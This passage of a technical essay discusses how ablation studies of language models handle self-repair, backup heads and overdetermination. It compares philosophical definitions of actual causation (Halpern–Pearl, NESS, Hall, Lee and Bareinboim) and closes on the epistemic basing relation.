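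In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

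Some of this was weaker suppression rather than one layer taking over from another. The blocks of neurons late in the network tended to lower the preferred token's score, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. The response was most predictable after removals at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the later changes. Almost all of it came from neurons lowering the score less.

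McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair and erasure with a small model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. In *self-repair*, f is 0 while x has its normal value and becomes u if someone changes x. In *erasure*, f is always −x. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, at u in self-repair and at 0 in erasure. So if an ablation doesn't change the output, a backup may have taken over, or another component may already have been cancelling the one removed.

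They also ask whether responsibility for the output belongs to the layer that acted in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed, and suggest using Halpern's work on actual causality to approach the question. Under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions, the route that acted is the cause in version 2. Whether this holds for a real model depends on whether its compensation has the structure of version 2.

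### By-products of the removal

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on special tasks. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

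Even some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later head or neuron could have compensated for them. The explanation was layer normalisation. Components add their outputs to a running total, and before the network converts this total into token scores, it divides it by a factor S that is proportional to the total's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller factor, S′, and every remaining contribution counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive

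change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for it. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. They recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablations and avoiding replacement with zero, which disturbs the factor most.

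They also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of the removed head's direct effect, though different neurons did this on different prompts.

Rescaling and released opposition can make a component look less important than it was, but neither can keep an answer correct on its own. Suppose that a main route contributes 8 towards an answer, an opposing component responds by contributing −4, and the answer needs a total of at least 3. Removing the main route also removes the opposition, so the total falls from 4 to 0. The loss is 4 instead of 8, so by Rushing and Nanda's measure half of it was repaired, yet the answer is now wrong. Rescaling only magnifies whatever contributions remain. If an answer survives the loss of its main mechanism, something else must already have been contributing to it or must have started to after the loss.

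### Telling the explanations apart

So there are four possible explanations when removing one component has little effect. They make different predictions about a second component before and after the removal. In the table, "recovery" means the part of the expected loss that does not occur.

| Explanation | Second component in the intact run | After the first is removed | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
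| Overdetermination | Pushes towards the answer | Pushes as before | Freezing the second component changes nothing |
| Preemption | Has no net push | Starts to push | Freezing it at its intact value undoes the recovery |
| Released opposition | Pushes against the answer | Pushes against it less | Freezing it at its intact value undoes the recovery |
| Rescaling | May do anything | Writes the same output, which counts for more | Freezing the normalisation factor undoes the recovery |

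Freezing the second component can't distinguish preemption from released opposition, so the experimenter also has to measure that component's contribution in the intact run. Preemption also requires that the first component suppresses the second.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran several of these checks on the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In their version of the experiment, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The researchers then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered once the name movers were removed. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed from the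 intact network alone.

A proof by Gong and colleagues explains why scores from the intact network do badly. It shows that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on any score computed for one component at a time in the intact network. In version 2, for example, the computing route writes nothing and changing C alone makes no difference, which is also true of a component with no connection to the output.

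Two controls count against the idea that the backups merely react to damage. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads, at similar depths in the network, whose removal did about as much harm. When these sets were removed instead, the ranking identified the backups slightly less well than chance. Holding the normalisation factors fixed made the backup signal clearer, so rescaling cannot be its source.

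They also removed the name movers while freezing the other heads they had identified at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference dropped sharply. This has the same form as freezing CW at 0 in version 2, which is what made recall the cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. But they measured the average logit difference over many prompts, so the result cannot show that preemption produced the answer to any particular prompt.

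Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, interpret self-repair differently. They point out that an ablation tests only one alternative value, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to it. They therefore varied the signal by degrees. Four models from different families judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the signal in these neurons to a strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 means no information about truth or falsity, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. They modelled the contribution of each later component as a straight line:

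E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it follows the signal (if positive) or opposes it (if negative). Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is opposition that is already present in the intact model and that ablation releases.

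A straight line rules out a backup that switches on suddenly at some threshold, but not one that the main component suppresses in proportion to its own strength. Let r be the strength of the recall signal, normally 1. A component that writes −r opposes recall in the normal run and writes nothing when recall is removed. A component that writes 1 − r writes nothing in the normal run and writes at full strength when recall is removed. Both lines have a slope of −1, so both components would count as "counterweights" in Ahmad and colleagues' terms, but only the second is a backup. The two differ in the value of "own", which is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

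The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature from each of the four models pushed against the verdict in the normal run, so released opposition describes them well. For the heads in GPT-2 small, a negative slope is consistent with both released opposition and backup. Gong and colleagues' ranking supports the backup reading for the eight known backups, because it places heads higher when their effect grows after the removal. The effect of an opposing head that merely became inactive would shrink.

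Both processes can occur in one network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until the suppression had almost vanished by the tenth removal.

Another experiment in the same work cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The backup heads then hardly responded, or responded slightly in the wrong direction. In this model, losing direct input from the retrieval heads is therefore not enough to activate the backup heads, and whatever normally suppresses them probably acts at least partly through other components.

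When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names too. Both groups may respond to the same signal that a name is needed, which the name movers usually cancel once they have acted. This would be a case of preemption. But the experiment also bypasses everything else between the two groups of heads, so it doesn't show that the name movers, rather than some other component, cancel the signal. The backups also copy names on some ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. "Backup" therefore describes what a head does on a certain kind of prompt, and the same head may be a main cause of the answer to another.

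Components often oppose each other even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling a layer's contribution strengthened the reversal. When they removed the contribution, some later layers stopped opposing it and wrote in its direction instead. They caution that this could be an unrelated form of self-repair, and that such extreme interventions create states that do not arise in normal use. The reversal pattern can't explain the backup name movers in GPT-2, which is one of the two families without it.

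The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small are therefore the best candidate for true preemption, at least for the average margin. Much of the other evidence for self-repair concerns opposition or rescaling. In those cases, there may be no spare mechanism, and the ablation may just have understated the importance of the ablated component.

### Causes that act at the same time

To illustrate how single ablations miss causes that act together, Mueller imagines two neurons that feed a third. Either one alone would bring the third close to its maximum, so removing just one has almost no effect, and a search that tests them separately would discard both. Mueller thinks this could happen often, because redundancy is common in neural networks. For example, researchers can delete many of a model's parts without much loss of performance. He also rejects the reply that missing a few causes is acceptable,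 because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that a single ablation would find the main component but not the backup. If the backup compensates fully, as in version 2, a single ablation finds neither. Ablating the name movers did cause a small drop, but only Gong and colleagues' further tests showed how much that drop understated the heads' contribution.

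Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thinks many apparent duplicates are additive instead.

Mueller considers the objection that overdetermination is a puzzle about events that either happen or don't, whereas the quantities in a network are continuous, and even a partial cause should leave some trace in them. He replies that continuous effects can still level off, as in his three-neuron example. Researchers also turn continuous effects into yes-or-no verdicts when they keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold.

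The model's choice of a token is also a yes-or-no outcome. In version 1, the effects of the routes on z add up, yet the answer is overdetermined, so Mueller's point about additive effects doesn't show that overdetermined *answers* are rare. Whenever the right token leads by a wide margin and any one of several contributions would have kept it ahead, the answer is overdetermined, even if the size of the margin is not.

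### Removing a component and restoring it

Mueller recommends testing components both by removing them (noising) and by restoring them (denoising). In the broken run below, neither route contains the right sum.

| Run | Version 1: z = 4R + 4C | Version 3: z = 2R + 2C |
|---|---|---|
| Working run | 8, right | 4, right |
| Working run with R removed | 4, right | 2, wrong |
| Broken run | 0, wrong | 0, wrong |
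| Broken run with R restored | 4, right | 2, wrong |

The two tests give opposite results because the computing route works during removal but is broken during restoration. Removing R therefore changes the answer only if the answer needs both routes, while restoring R recovers the answer only if R is enough alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this contrast between removal and restoration to sort the connections in a circuit. They treat the connections into a component as a logic gate. An *AND gate* needs all its inputs, an *OR gate* needs any one of them, and in an *additive gate* (they write "ADDER") each input contributes separately. Removal finds AND and additive connections, while restoration finds OR and additive ones. They therefore ran both searches on the same model and labelled a connection AND if only removal found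 it, OR if only restoration found it, and additive if both did.

This also explains why repeated searches for a circuit can disagree. A search that removes connections one at a time without restoring them will drop one input to a two-input OR gate, because the other still works. The remaining input then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. The order of testing determines which input the search keeps. Chen and colleagues ran three search methods repeatedly with different random seeds, and the circuits varied less when the searches combined removal with restoration.

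The labels were tested in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, by removing one or two inputs to the same component. Removing one input did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but little damage for OR gates. For additive gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. The labels also fit what the heads do. Inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect the repeated name, whereas an AND gate usually combined different functions. The three name movers fed into the final output additively, which suggests that they are not duplicates in their effect on the margin.

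These tests cannot distinguish version 2 from version 1, so a backup could also receive the label OR. The OR gates therefore may not be examples of the overdetermination that Mueller could not find in 2024.

The measure of damage can also create apparent OR gates. Chen and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that z in version 1 is the logit difference between two candidate answers. Removing one route lowers z from 8 to 4, but the probability of the right answer falls only from 99.97 to 98.2 percent, a divergence of about 0.016. Removing both routes lowers the probability to 50 percent, a divergence of about 0.69. Restoring one route then produces a divergence of about 1.3 from the 50 percent output. By this measure the two routes look like an OR gate, although their contributions to z are exactly additive.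 Some of the OR gates in GPT-2 small may therefore come from converting scores into probabilities, not from duplicates inside the network.

The proportions of the three gates also depended on the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of each, while the other two found far fewer OR connections. Chen and colleagues chose circuits of equal size for the removal and restoration searches because additive connections would otherwise be mislabelled. Since the searches average over many prompts, a label describes how a connection generally behaves. To show that two mechanisms overdetermined a particular answer, an experimenter would first have to find both pushing towards it in the intact run. The experimenter would then have to show, on the same prompt, that the answer survives removing either mechanism while the other is frozen, but does not survive removing both.

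## Causes that produce an answer and causes that only choose the route

Ablation and restoration both test for *dependence*, which is whether an answer changes when part of the network changes. Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that the word "cause" also covers *production*, in which one event helps to bring another about. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, her throw produces the breakage, but the breakage doesn't depend on her throw because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

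Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy is flying to bomb a target, and Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot only removed an obstacle. A network has the same structure when one component inhibits another that would have suppressed the answer.

According to Hall, production and dependence obey different principles. Production is transitive, so if C produces D and D produces E, then C produces E. It works through an unbroken series of intermediate events. It is also intrinsic, so whether a process produces its outcome depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. Dependence has none of these features, but it can involve omissions, which in Hall's view produce nothing.

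Intrinsicness offers a way to identify the producer in version 2 of the two-route network, where the computing route is a backup. In both the actual run and a run in which C is 0, R and RW are 1, CW is 0 and z is 4. With C at 0 there is no backup, so the answer depends on recall, and recall clearly produced it. If production is intrinsic, recall also produced the answer in the actual run, because the same process took place. Hall calls the simpler case, here the run with C at 0, a "blueprint". For a real model, an experimenter would need a prompt on which the backup lacks the answer while the main mechanism behaves as before. The match would never be perfect, and Hall leaves open how close it has to be.

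### The switch

In version 4, the answer is right whichever route the switch S selects. The Halpern–Pearl definition still counts S = 1 as a cause of the right answer, because with CW frozen at 0, neither route writes if S is set to 0. If S had been 0, S = 0 would count as a cause for the same reason, with RW frozen instead of CW.

Lewis's older account, which defines causation by a chain of dependences, does worse. In version 4, RW depends on the switch S and the answer depends on RW, so the account counts S as a cause. In version 2, the chain breaks after RW because removing RW activates the backup, so the account does not count the recall route as a cause, even though that route supplied the answer.

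Hall's notion of production doesn't obviously exclude the switch, S, either. S made the recall route write, and what the route wrote made the answer right. If production is transitive, S seems to have produced the answer too.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Another approach, the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), comes from the law. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed it, and Richard Wright developed it. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". If someone dies of poison, for example, it is unclear whether the set has to include the victim's lack of immunity.

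*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) defines causation using causal models. A set of values is sufficient for a variable's value if that variable's equation gives the value whatever values the other variables take. A cause may be part of such a set directly or act through a chain of such steps. According to Beckers, an earlier formal version, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), does not count some but-for causes as causes.

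The NESS test works well on the first three versions of the network. In version 1, R = 1 and C = 1 are each sufficient for a right answer, so both are causes. In version 2, R = 1 is sufficient for RW = 1, which is sufficient for a right answer, while C = 1 adds nothing to any sufficient set, so R = 1 is a cause and C = 1 is not. In version 3, the two are sufficient only together, so each is necessary to the set and both are causes. But the test also counts the switch in version 4 as a cause, since S = 1 is sufficient for RW = 1. And when the backup in version 2 takes over, the test oddly counts the recall route's failure to hold the sum as a cause of the right answer, because R = 0 leads to RW = 0, which together with C = 1 is sufficient for CW = 1.

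Beckers and Joost Vennekens had already proposed a stricter definition in 2017, which they extended in 2018 with conditions about timing. It requires that a cause pass the NESS test and that some other value of the same variable fail it for the same outcome. This excludes the switch, because S = 0 would also have led to a right answer, through CW. But it also excludes recall in version 2, because R = 0 would have led to a right answer through the backup.

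Beckers's 2020 definition therefore compares paths. The alternative value only has to fail the NESS test along the path that the actual cause took, or along part of it. In version 2, R = 1 acts through RW, whereas R = 0 would act through CW as well, so recall is a cause again. But S = 1 and S = 0 also act through different variables, so the switch is a cause again too. Beckers compares paths because a cause may make a difference to *how* an outcome comes about. The switch does make that difference, so counting it as a cause is a mistake only if changing how the answer comes about isn't enough to cause it.

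Lee and Bareinboim consider it a mistake and propose a definition that counts recall, but not the switch, as a cause. The table applies their comparison to the two-route network and adds the plain NESS test.

| Definition | Version 1: is R a cause? | Version 2: is R a cause? | Version 4: is S a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl | Yes (in the 2015 version, only as part of the pair) | Yes | Yes |
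| NESS test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | Yes | No | No |
| Beckers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Yes | Yes | No |

### Productive actual causation

To test whether X = x caused an outcome, Lee and Bareinboim choose an alternative value x′ and, if necessary, a witness. They restrict the witness to variables that keep their actual values when X changes to x′, but they may set those variables to any values they like. X = x is a cause if some choice of this kind meets three conditions:

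1. Dependence: changing X to x′ and setting the witness changes the outcome, and no smaller part of this combined change could do so.
2. Production: there is a path from X to the outcome on which every intermediate variable changes value in the test and is itself a cause of the outcome.
3. Asymmetry: if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the dependence and production conditions for the same outcome.

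In version 2, setting R to 0 changes both RW and CW, so neither can be a witness. C does not change, so we can set it to 0. When R and C are both 0, neither route writes and the answer is wrong. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the answer right, so recall meets the dependence condition. It meets the production condition because its path runs through RW, which drops from 1 to 0 in the test and is itself a cause, since the answer is wrong when RW and C are both 0. It also meets the asymmetry condition. If R starts at 0, the backup supplies the right answer, and changing R to 1 makes recall write, so the answer is right whatever C is. R = 0 therefore fails the dependence condition. Since recall meets all three conditions, it is a cause.

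The computing route fails the test. Setting C and R to 0 makes the answer wrong, but the only path from C to the answer runs through CW, which is 0 in both the actual run and the test. C therefore did not produce the answer.

In version 4, setting S to 0 changes RW and CW, so no variable can serve as a witness. The answer is still right, so S fails the dependence condition. RW passes because it is a but-for cause. Under the definition, the recall route's writing is therefore a cause of the answer, but the switch that selected that route is not.

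Another advantage of this approach for networks is that its main test uses a state that a prompt could produce. Lee and Bareinboim's test sets R and C to 0, which could happen on a prompt where neither route holds the sum. Only their additional check on RW needs an ablation. By contrast, the Halpern–Pearl test under the 2015 definition had to freeze the backup in a state that no prompt could produce.

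Their "production" is weaker than Hall's, though. They count a fighter pilot who shoots down an interceptor as a cause of the bombing that follows, and a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death. So a component that only silences a suppressor could be a cause of the answer under their definition, but it would not be a producer in Hall's sense.

### When a backup looks like a switch

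If an analyst models version 2 without RW and CW, and treats the computing route's readiness as a fixed background condition, the answer is right when R is 1, because recall writes it, and right when R is 0, because the backup does. Leaving RW and CW out of version 4 gives the same equation with S in place of R, so a definition that uses only the equations cannot distinguish the two cases. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that, in this coarse model, any definition that rejects the switch as a cause must also reject recall.

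They recommend adding intermediate variables, but RW and CW alone are not enough. If C is missing, setting R to 0 changes both of them and leaves no witness, so recall does not count as a cause. If the model includes C but omits RW and CW, the answer is right whenever R or C is 1, as in version 1, and both routes wrongly count as causes. The model has to represent both the backup's readiness and what each route actually wrote.

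In an example from Beckers, a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. Beckers counts the trainee's shot as a cause of death. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, it is not a cause if the model has the supervisor shoot exactly when the trainee does not, because this is the structure of a switch. They suggest recording in the outcome whose shot was fatal, or borrowing a legal doctrine that treats a voluntary act as independent of what prompted it. But the trainee's shot also counts as a cause under their definition if the model has a variable for whether the supervisor was ready to fire, because the victim would live if she was not ready and the trainee did not shoot. The disagreement may therefore come more from the model than from the two ideas of causation.

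Recording the manner of the outcome is less useful for a language model. In Lee and Bareinboim's example, two people send files to a server, and the final file shows whose version the server kept. But the token "85" is the same whether the model recalled it or calculated it. Unless the two routes produce different scores, evidence of which one the model used has to come from inside the network.

### Attention and routers

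Many networks contain components that select a pathway. An attention head assigns weights to positions in the text and combines the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. The attention weights and the router's choice correspond to S, and the information at the positions and the outputs of the blocks are the content.

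Lee and Bareinboim's closest example is a multiplexer, a device that copies one of two inputs according to a control signal. In terms of the two-route network, the answer is right if S and R are both 1, or if S is 0 and C is 1. Suppose all three are 1. S = 1 meets the dependence condition with C = 0 as its witness. S = 0 would have met it too, with R = 0 as the witness, so the asymmetry condition excludes the selector S. R passes because the answer is wrong without it.

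Lee and Bareinboim work out only the selector's status, but the definition also, awkwardly, counts the unselected input, C, as a cause. This is because setting both C and S to 0 makes the answer wrong, while changing either one alone does not. C acts on the answer directly in this model, so there is no intermediate variable to check, and C = 0 would not itself have met the dependence condition. Adding the variables RW and CW solves the problem, because CW is 0 throughout the test and C then fails the production condition.

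The model must also treat the two routes alike. If it includes C but leaves out R, the answer is right whenever S or C is 1. This is the same structure as version 1, so the selector counts as a cause.

Analysing a router or an attention head this way requires separate variables for the selection, the content available on each pathway, and what each pathway writes after the selection. It also requires knowing what would have happened on the other path. For a router, this means forcing the token through a block that the model skipped. If the answer changes, the router's choice was a but-for cause and no special theory is needed. If the answer stays the same, the router may have been a mere switch.

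Attention weights are rarely all-or-nothing, and an attention head acts as a clean switch only when nearly all its weight is on one pathway. If a is the weight on recall, then z = 4aR + 4(1 − a)C. When both routes hold the right sum, z is 4 for any a. At a = 0.8, removing the recalled content lowers z to 0.8 and makes the answer wrong, while removing the computed content lowers it to 3.2, which is still enough for the right answer. At a = 0.5, removing either lowers z to 2, so the answer needs both, as in version 3.

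### Causation without an alternative

In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) keep all the equations of a causal model but discard some of the actual values, until the model no longer determines whether the outcome occurs. They count an event as a cause if adding it back guarantees the outcome, and still guarantees it when any of the actual values are set by intervention.

In version 1, we can discard every value, which leaves the answer open. Adding R = 1 then guarantees that the answer is right, so recall is a cause by itself. Computation is a cause for the same reason. We don't need to ask what would have happened without either route, or choose an "off" value for the candidate. In version 2, adding R = 1 also guarantees a right answer. Adding C = 1 does too, but not once we force CW to its actual value of 0, because the answer then depends on whether recall writes. C is therefore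 not a cause.

Switches are harder to handle. The equations of version 4 guarantee a right answer before we add anything, so the outcome is never open and S is not a cause. But RW isn't a cause either, for the same reason, which leaves the answer without one. If we add variables for what the two routes hold, S counts as a cause, because knowing only that R is 1 leaves the answer open and adding S = 1 settles it. These results apply to the preliminary form of the definition. Andreas and Günther add a requirement that a cause make a weak kind of difference, specifically to handle certain switches, and report that the final version handles overdetermination, preemption and switches.

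Lee and Bareinboim believe their definition is the first in the standard framework to do this. That depends on what counts as standard, since Andreas and Günther also use structural equations but allow values to be missing. Their definition covers only yes-or-no variables, although they say a few changes would extend it.

The 2022 test does not completely avoid causally impossible situations, although Andreas and Günther argue in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that an analysis like theirs does not need them. To exclude the computing route in version 2, the test forces CW to 0 while C is 1 and leaves open whether recall writes. This includes the impossible case where neither route writes. The test also takes a lot of work to apply to a trained network, which cannot run with values missing. An experimenter would have to show that the answer is right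 for every way of filling in the missing values, much as Strobel and colleagues did when they bounded the possible scores.

### The boulder and the hiker

A reader who follows the arrows in a circuit diagram from the prompt to the answer can safely treat everything along the way as a cause only if causation is transitive. Dependence is not transitive, as a well-known example from Hall shows. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

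The same thing happens in a network if an early component adds a misleading signal and also activates a later one that cancels it. Removing the later component makes the answer wrong, but removing the early one eliminates both the misleading signal and its cancellation, so the answer stays right.

Andreas and Günther use a more detailed version of the story to argue against definitions that freeze actual events. If the boulder had not come loose but had somehow still been rolling, the hiker would not have ducked and would have been hit. So if we freeze the rolling, the boulder's coming loose counts as a cause of the hiker's survival. They ask why we may freeze Billy's rock in mid-air but not the rolling boulder. Lee and Bareinboim's definition lets us freeze neither, because both respond to the candidate cause. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause under their definition, because Billy's throw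 doesn't respond to hers and so can serve as the witness. Halpern and Pearl accept that causation isn't transitive on their definition, and note that the problem arises even if omissions don't count as causes.

Mueller restates two sets of conditions from Halpern that make dependence transitive. Suppose B lies between A and C. The first set requires that one value of A leads to one value of B, which by itself leads to one value of C. It also requires that a different value of A leads to a different value of B, and that those two together lead to a different value of C. The boulder example fails this second requirement because the hiker survives in both cases. The second set requires that A can bring about every possible value of B and that every path from A to C goes through B. The example fails this set too, because the boulder can also affect the hiker by hitting her.

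Mueller expects both sets to fail in most neural networks. Many neurons usually influence B, so A alone rarely determines B's value. Information can also usually get from A to C without passing through B. A layer's whole output may be a bottleneck, but such a large unit is hard to interpret. He therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

Requiring every component to affect the final answer creates a different problem, which Mueller illustrates with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had studied how it continues numbered lists, such as by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They built their circuit from *features* because these are easier to interpret than single neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space, identified by a second trained network. The circuit combined a mechanism that copies earlier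 parts of a list with one that finds the next item in a sequence. The succession feature, in layer 3, had no incoming connections, so the circuit did not show how the model computed it.

Mueller ran the same search but measured effects on the succession feature instead of on the predicted token. The new circuit contained a chain of earlier features, in which features in layer 0 responded to particular numbers, some in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and some in layer 2 to increasing sequences. Another chain started with commas and led to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. The succession feature thus seems to respond mainly to numerical succession, which the original circuit could not show.

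The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample. Mueller interpreted the features by hand and calls the case an anecdote. Still, the case shows that a search can omit the steps that built an important component if it keeps only what measurably affects the answer. On Hall's view, if those steps produced the succession feature and the feature produced "4", the steps also helped produce "4". Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, each step would need a separate test of whether it caused the answer.

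### What "produced this answer" asks for

Hall thinks that different questions call for different relations, and that decisions call for dependence. If your team will win without you and will probably lose if you play, you should stay on the bench, even though you could help produce a win only by playing. Similarly, an engineer deciding whether to delete the recall route in version 2 needs to know that the model would still give the same answer to this prompt without it.

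Some explanations also need to cite what the outcome depended on. If someone asks why the window broke *even though* Billy was running to stop Suzy from throwing, the right reply is that Billy tripped. Similarly, if someone asks why a model was right despite a misleading cue in the prompt, the correct reply may be to name a component that suppressed the cue, although that component contributed nothing else to the answer.

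But asking which mechanism produced an answer means asking what led up to it, which requires the concept of production. In version 2 the recall route produced the answer, although the answer did not depend on it. In version 1 both routes produced it. Hall adds that such a verdict can change with the level of description. One unit may seem to contribute directly to another when, inside the receiving unit, it actually removes an inhibition.

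In version 4, the switch selected recall, and recall produced the answer. Someone who asks why the model recalled the sum instead of calculating it is asking about RW, not Y, and S is a but-for cause of RW. The switch is therefore important to explaining how the model got its answer, even if it didn't affect whether the answer was right.

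## What it takes for a belief to be based on a reason

In version 2 of the two-route network, both routes hold the right sum, but only recall produces the answer. Similarly, a person can have several good reasons for a belief and hold it for only one of them. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the *basing relation*.

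*Believing For a Reason* (Turri, 2011) describes a juror who has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty, but ignores it and believes he is guilty because a coin she tosses lands heads. Her belief has *propositional* justification, since she has good reasons for it, but it lacks *doxastic* justification, which requires that she hold the belief because of those reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most philosophers think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, but that being based on a reason isn't enough to make a belief justified.

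We can apply these ideas to the network by treating its internal states R and C as reasons and its answer as the belief, although philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs.

### Reasons as causes

The standard view is that a reason must help to cause the belief. On the minimal version, which Schönherr calls "Basing Causalism", a belief is based on a reason only if the reason is part of the belief's causal history. Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* presents the main argument for causal accounts, which goes back to Donald Davidson's 1963 work on action. Someone may have many good reasons to take an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella matches their outfit, and it doubles as a walking stick. They may take it for only one of these reasons, and it is hard to say which without asking what caused the action. Similarly, a list of the routes in a neural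 network that hold the right sum doesn't show which of them the answer came from.

Turri bases his argument for the causal view on the idea that reasons make a difference. If we learn that an eyewitness's testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, a juror believes the defendant is guilty, we conclude that the testimony was not the juror's reason. Something must also explain why a person who has two reasons available for a belief sometimes bases it on only one of them. Causation would explain both facts, and Turri argues that no existing non-causal account does.

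The first premise causes problems when there is a duplicate or a backup. In version 1, removing recall changes how strongly the network favours the answer, but in version 2 it changes neither that strength nor the answer. Taken literally, Turri's premise would then mean that the answer is not based on recall, even though no other route wrote anything. Turri accepts that overdetermining causes are causes, but says he has no clear intuitions about whether each one makes a difference. The premise is more plausible if "making a difference" lets us hold the backup fixed, as Halpern and Pearl do.

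The simpler *dispositional* account has the same problem. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes it as the view that a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. For a network, this amounts to the but-for test, so the account implies that the answer in versions 1 and 2 is based on neither route.

Causal accounts also differ over when the reason must affect the belief. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, distinguish reasons that figure in a belief's history from reasons that now sustain it. Most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so whatever sustains the belief today is probably not what first caused it. The basis of a language model's answer may change in the same way. The model may recall "85" the first time, but may copy the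 number from the conversation if the user asks it to repeat the answer.

### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer tried to show that a belief can be based on a reason that does not cause it. In his example, a lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence indicates that he committed seven of them, and everyone assumes that he also committed the eighth. The lawyer trusts tarot cards and comes to believe from a reading that the client is innocent of the eighth murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the same thing and recognizes that it is sound. But the murders are so horrifying that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. The argument alone could not overcome this desire, so only faith in the cards sustains the belief.

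Lehrer thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and such knowledge requires basing, the belief is based on an argument that didn't cause it. Alvin Goldman replied that if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer doesn't seem to know, or even justifiably believe, that the client is innocent. Robert Audi added that the lawyer would have believed the opposite if the cards had indicated it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, objects that this reply depends on the cards being unreliable. We could suppose that they are reliable and that the lawyer knows it. But then the cards themselves would give the lawyer a good reason, which makes it harder to tell whether the argument contributes anything. Turri sides with Goldman but admits he has found no way to argue for this verdict without assuming it.

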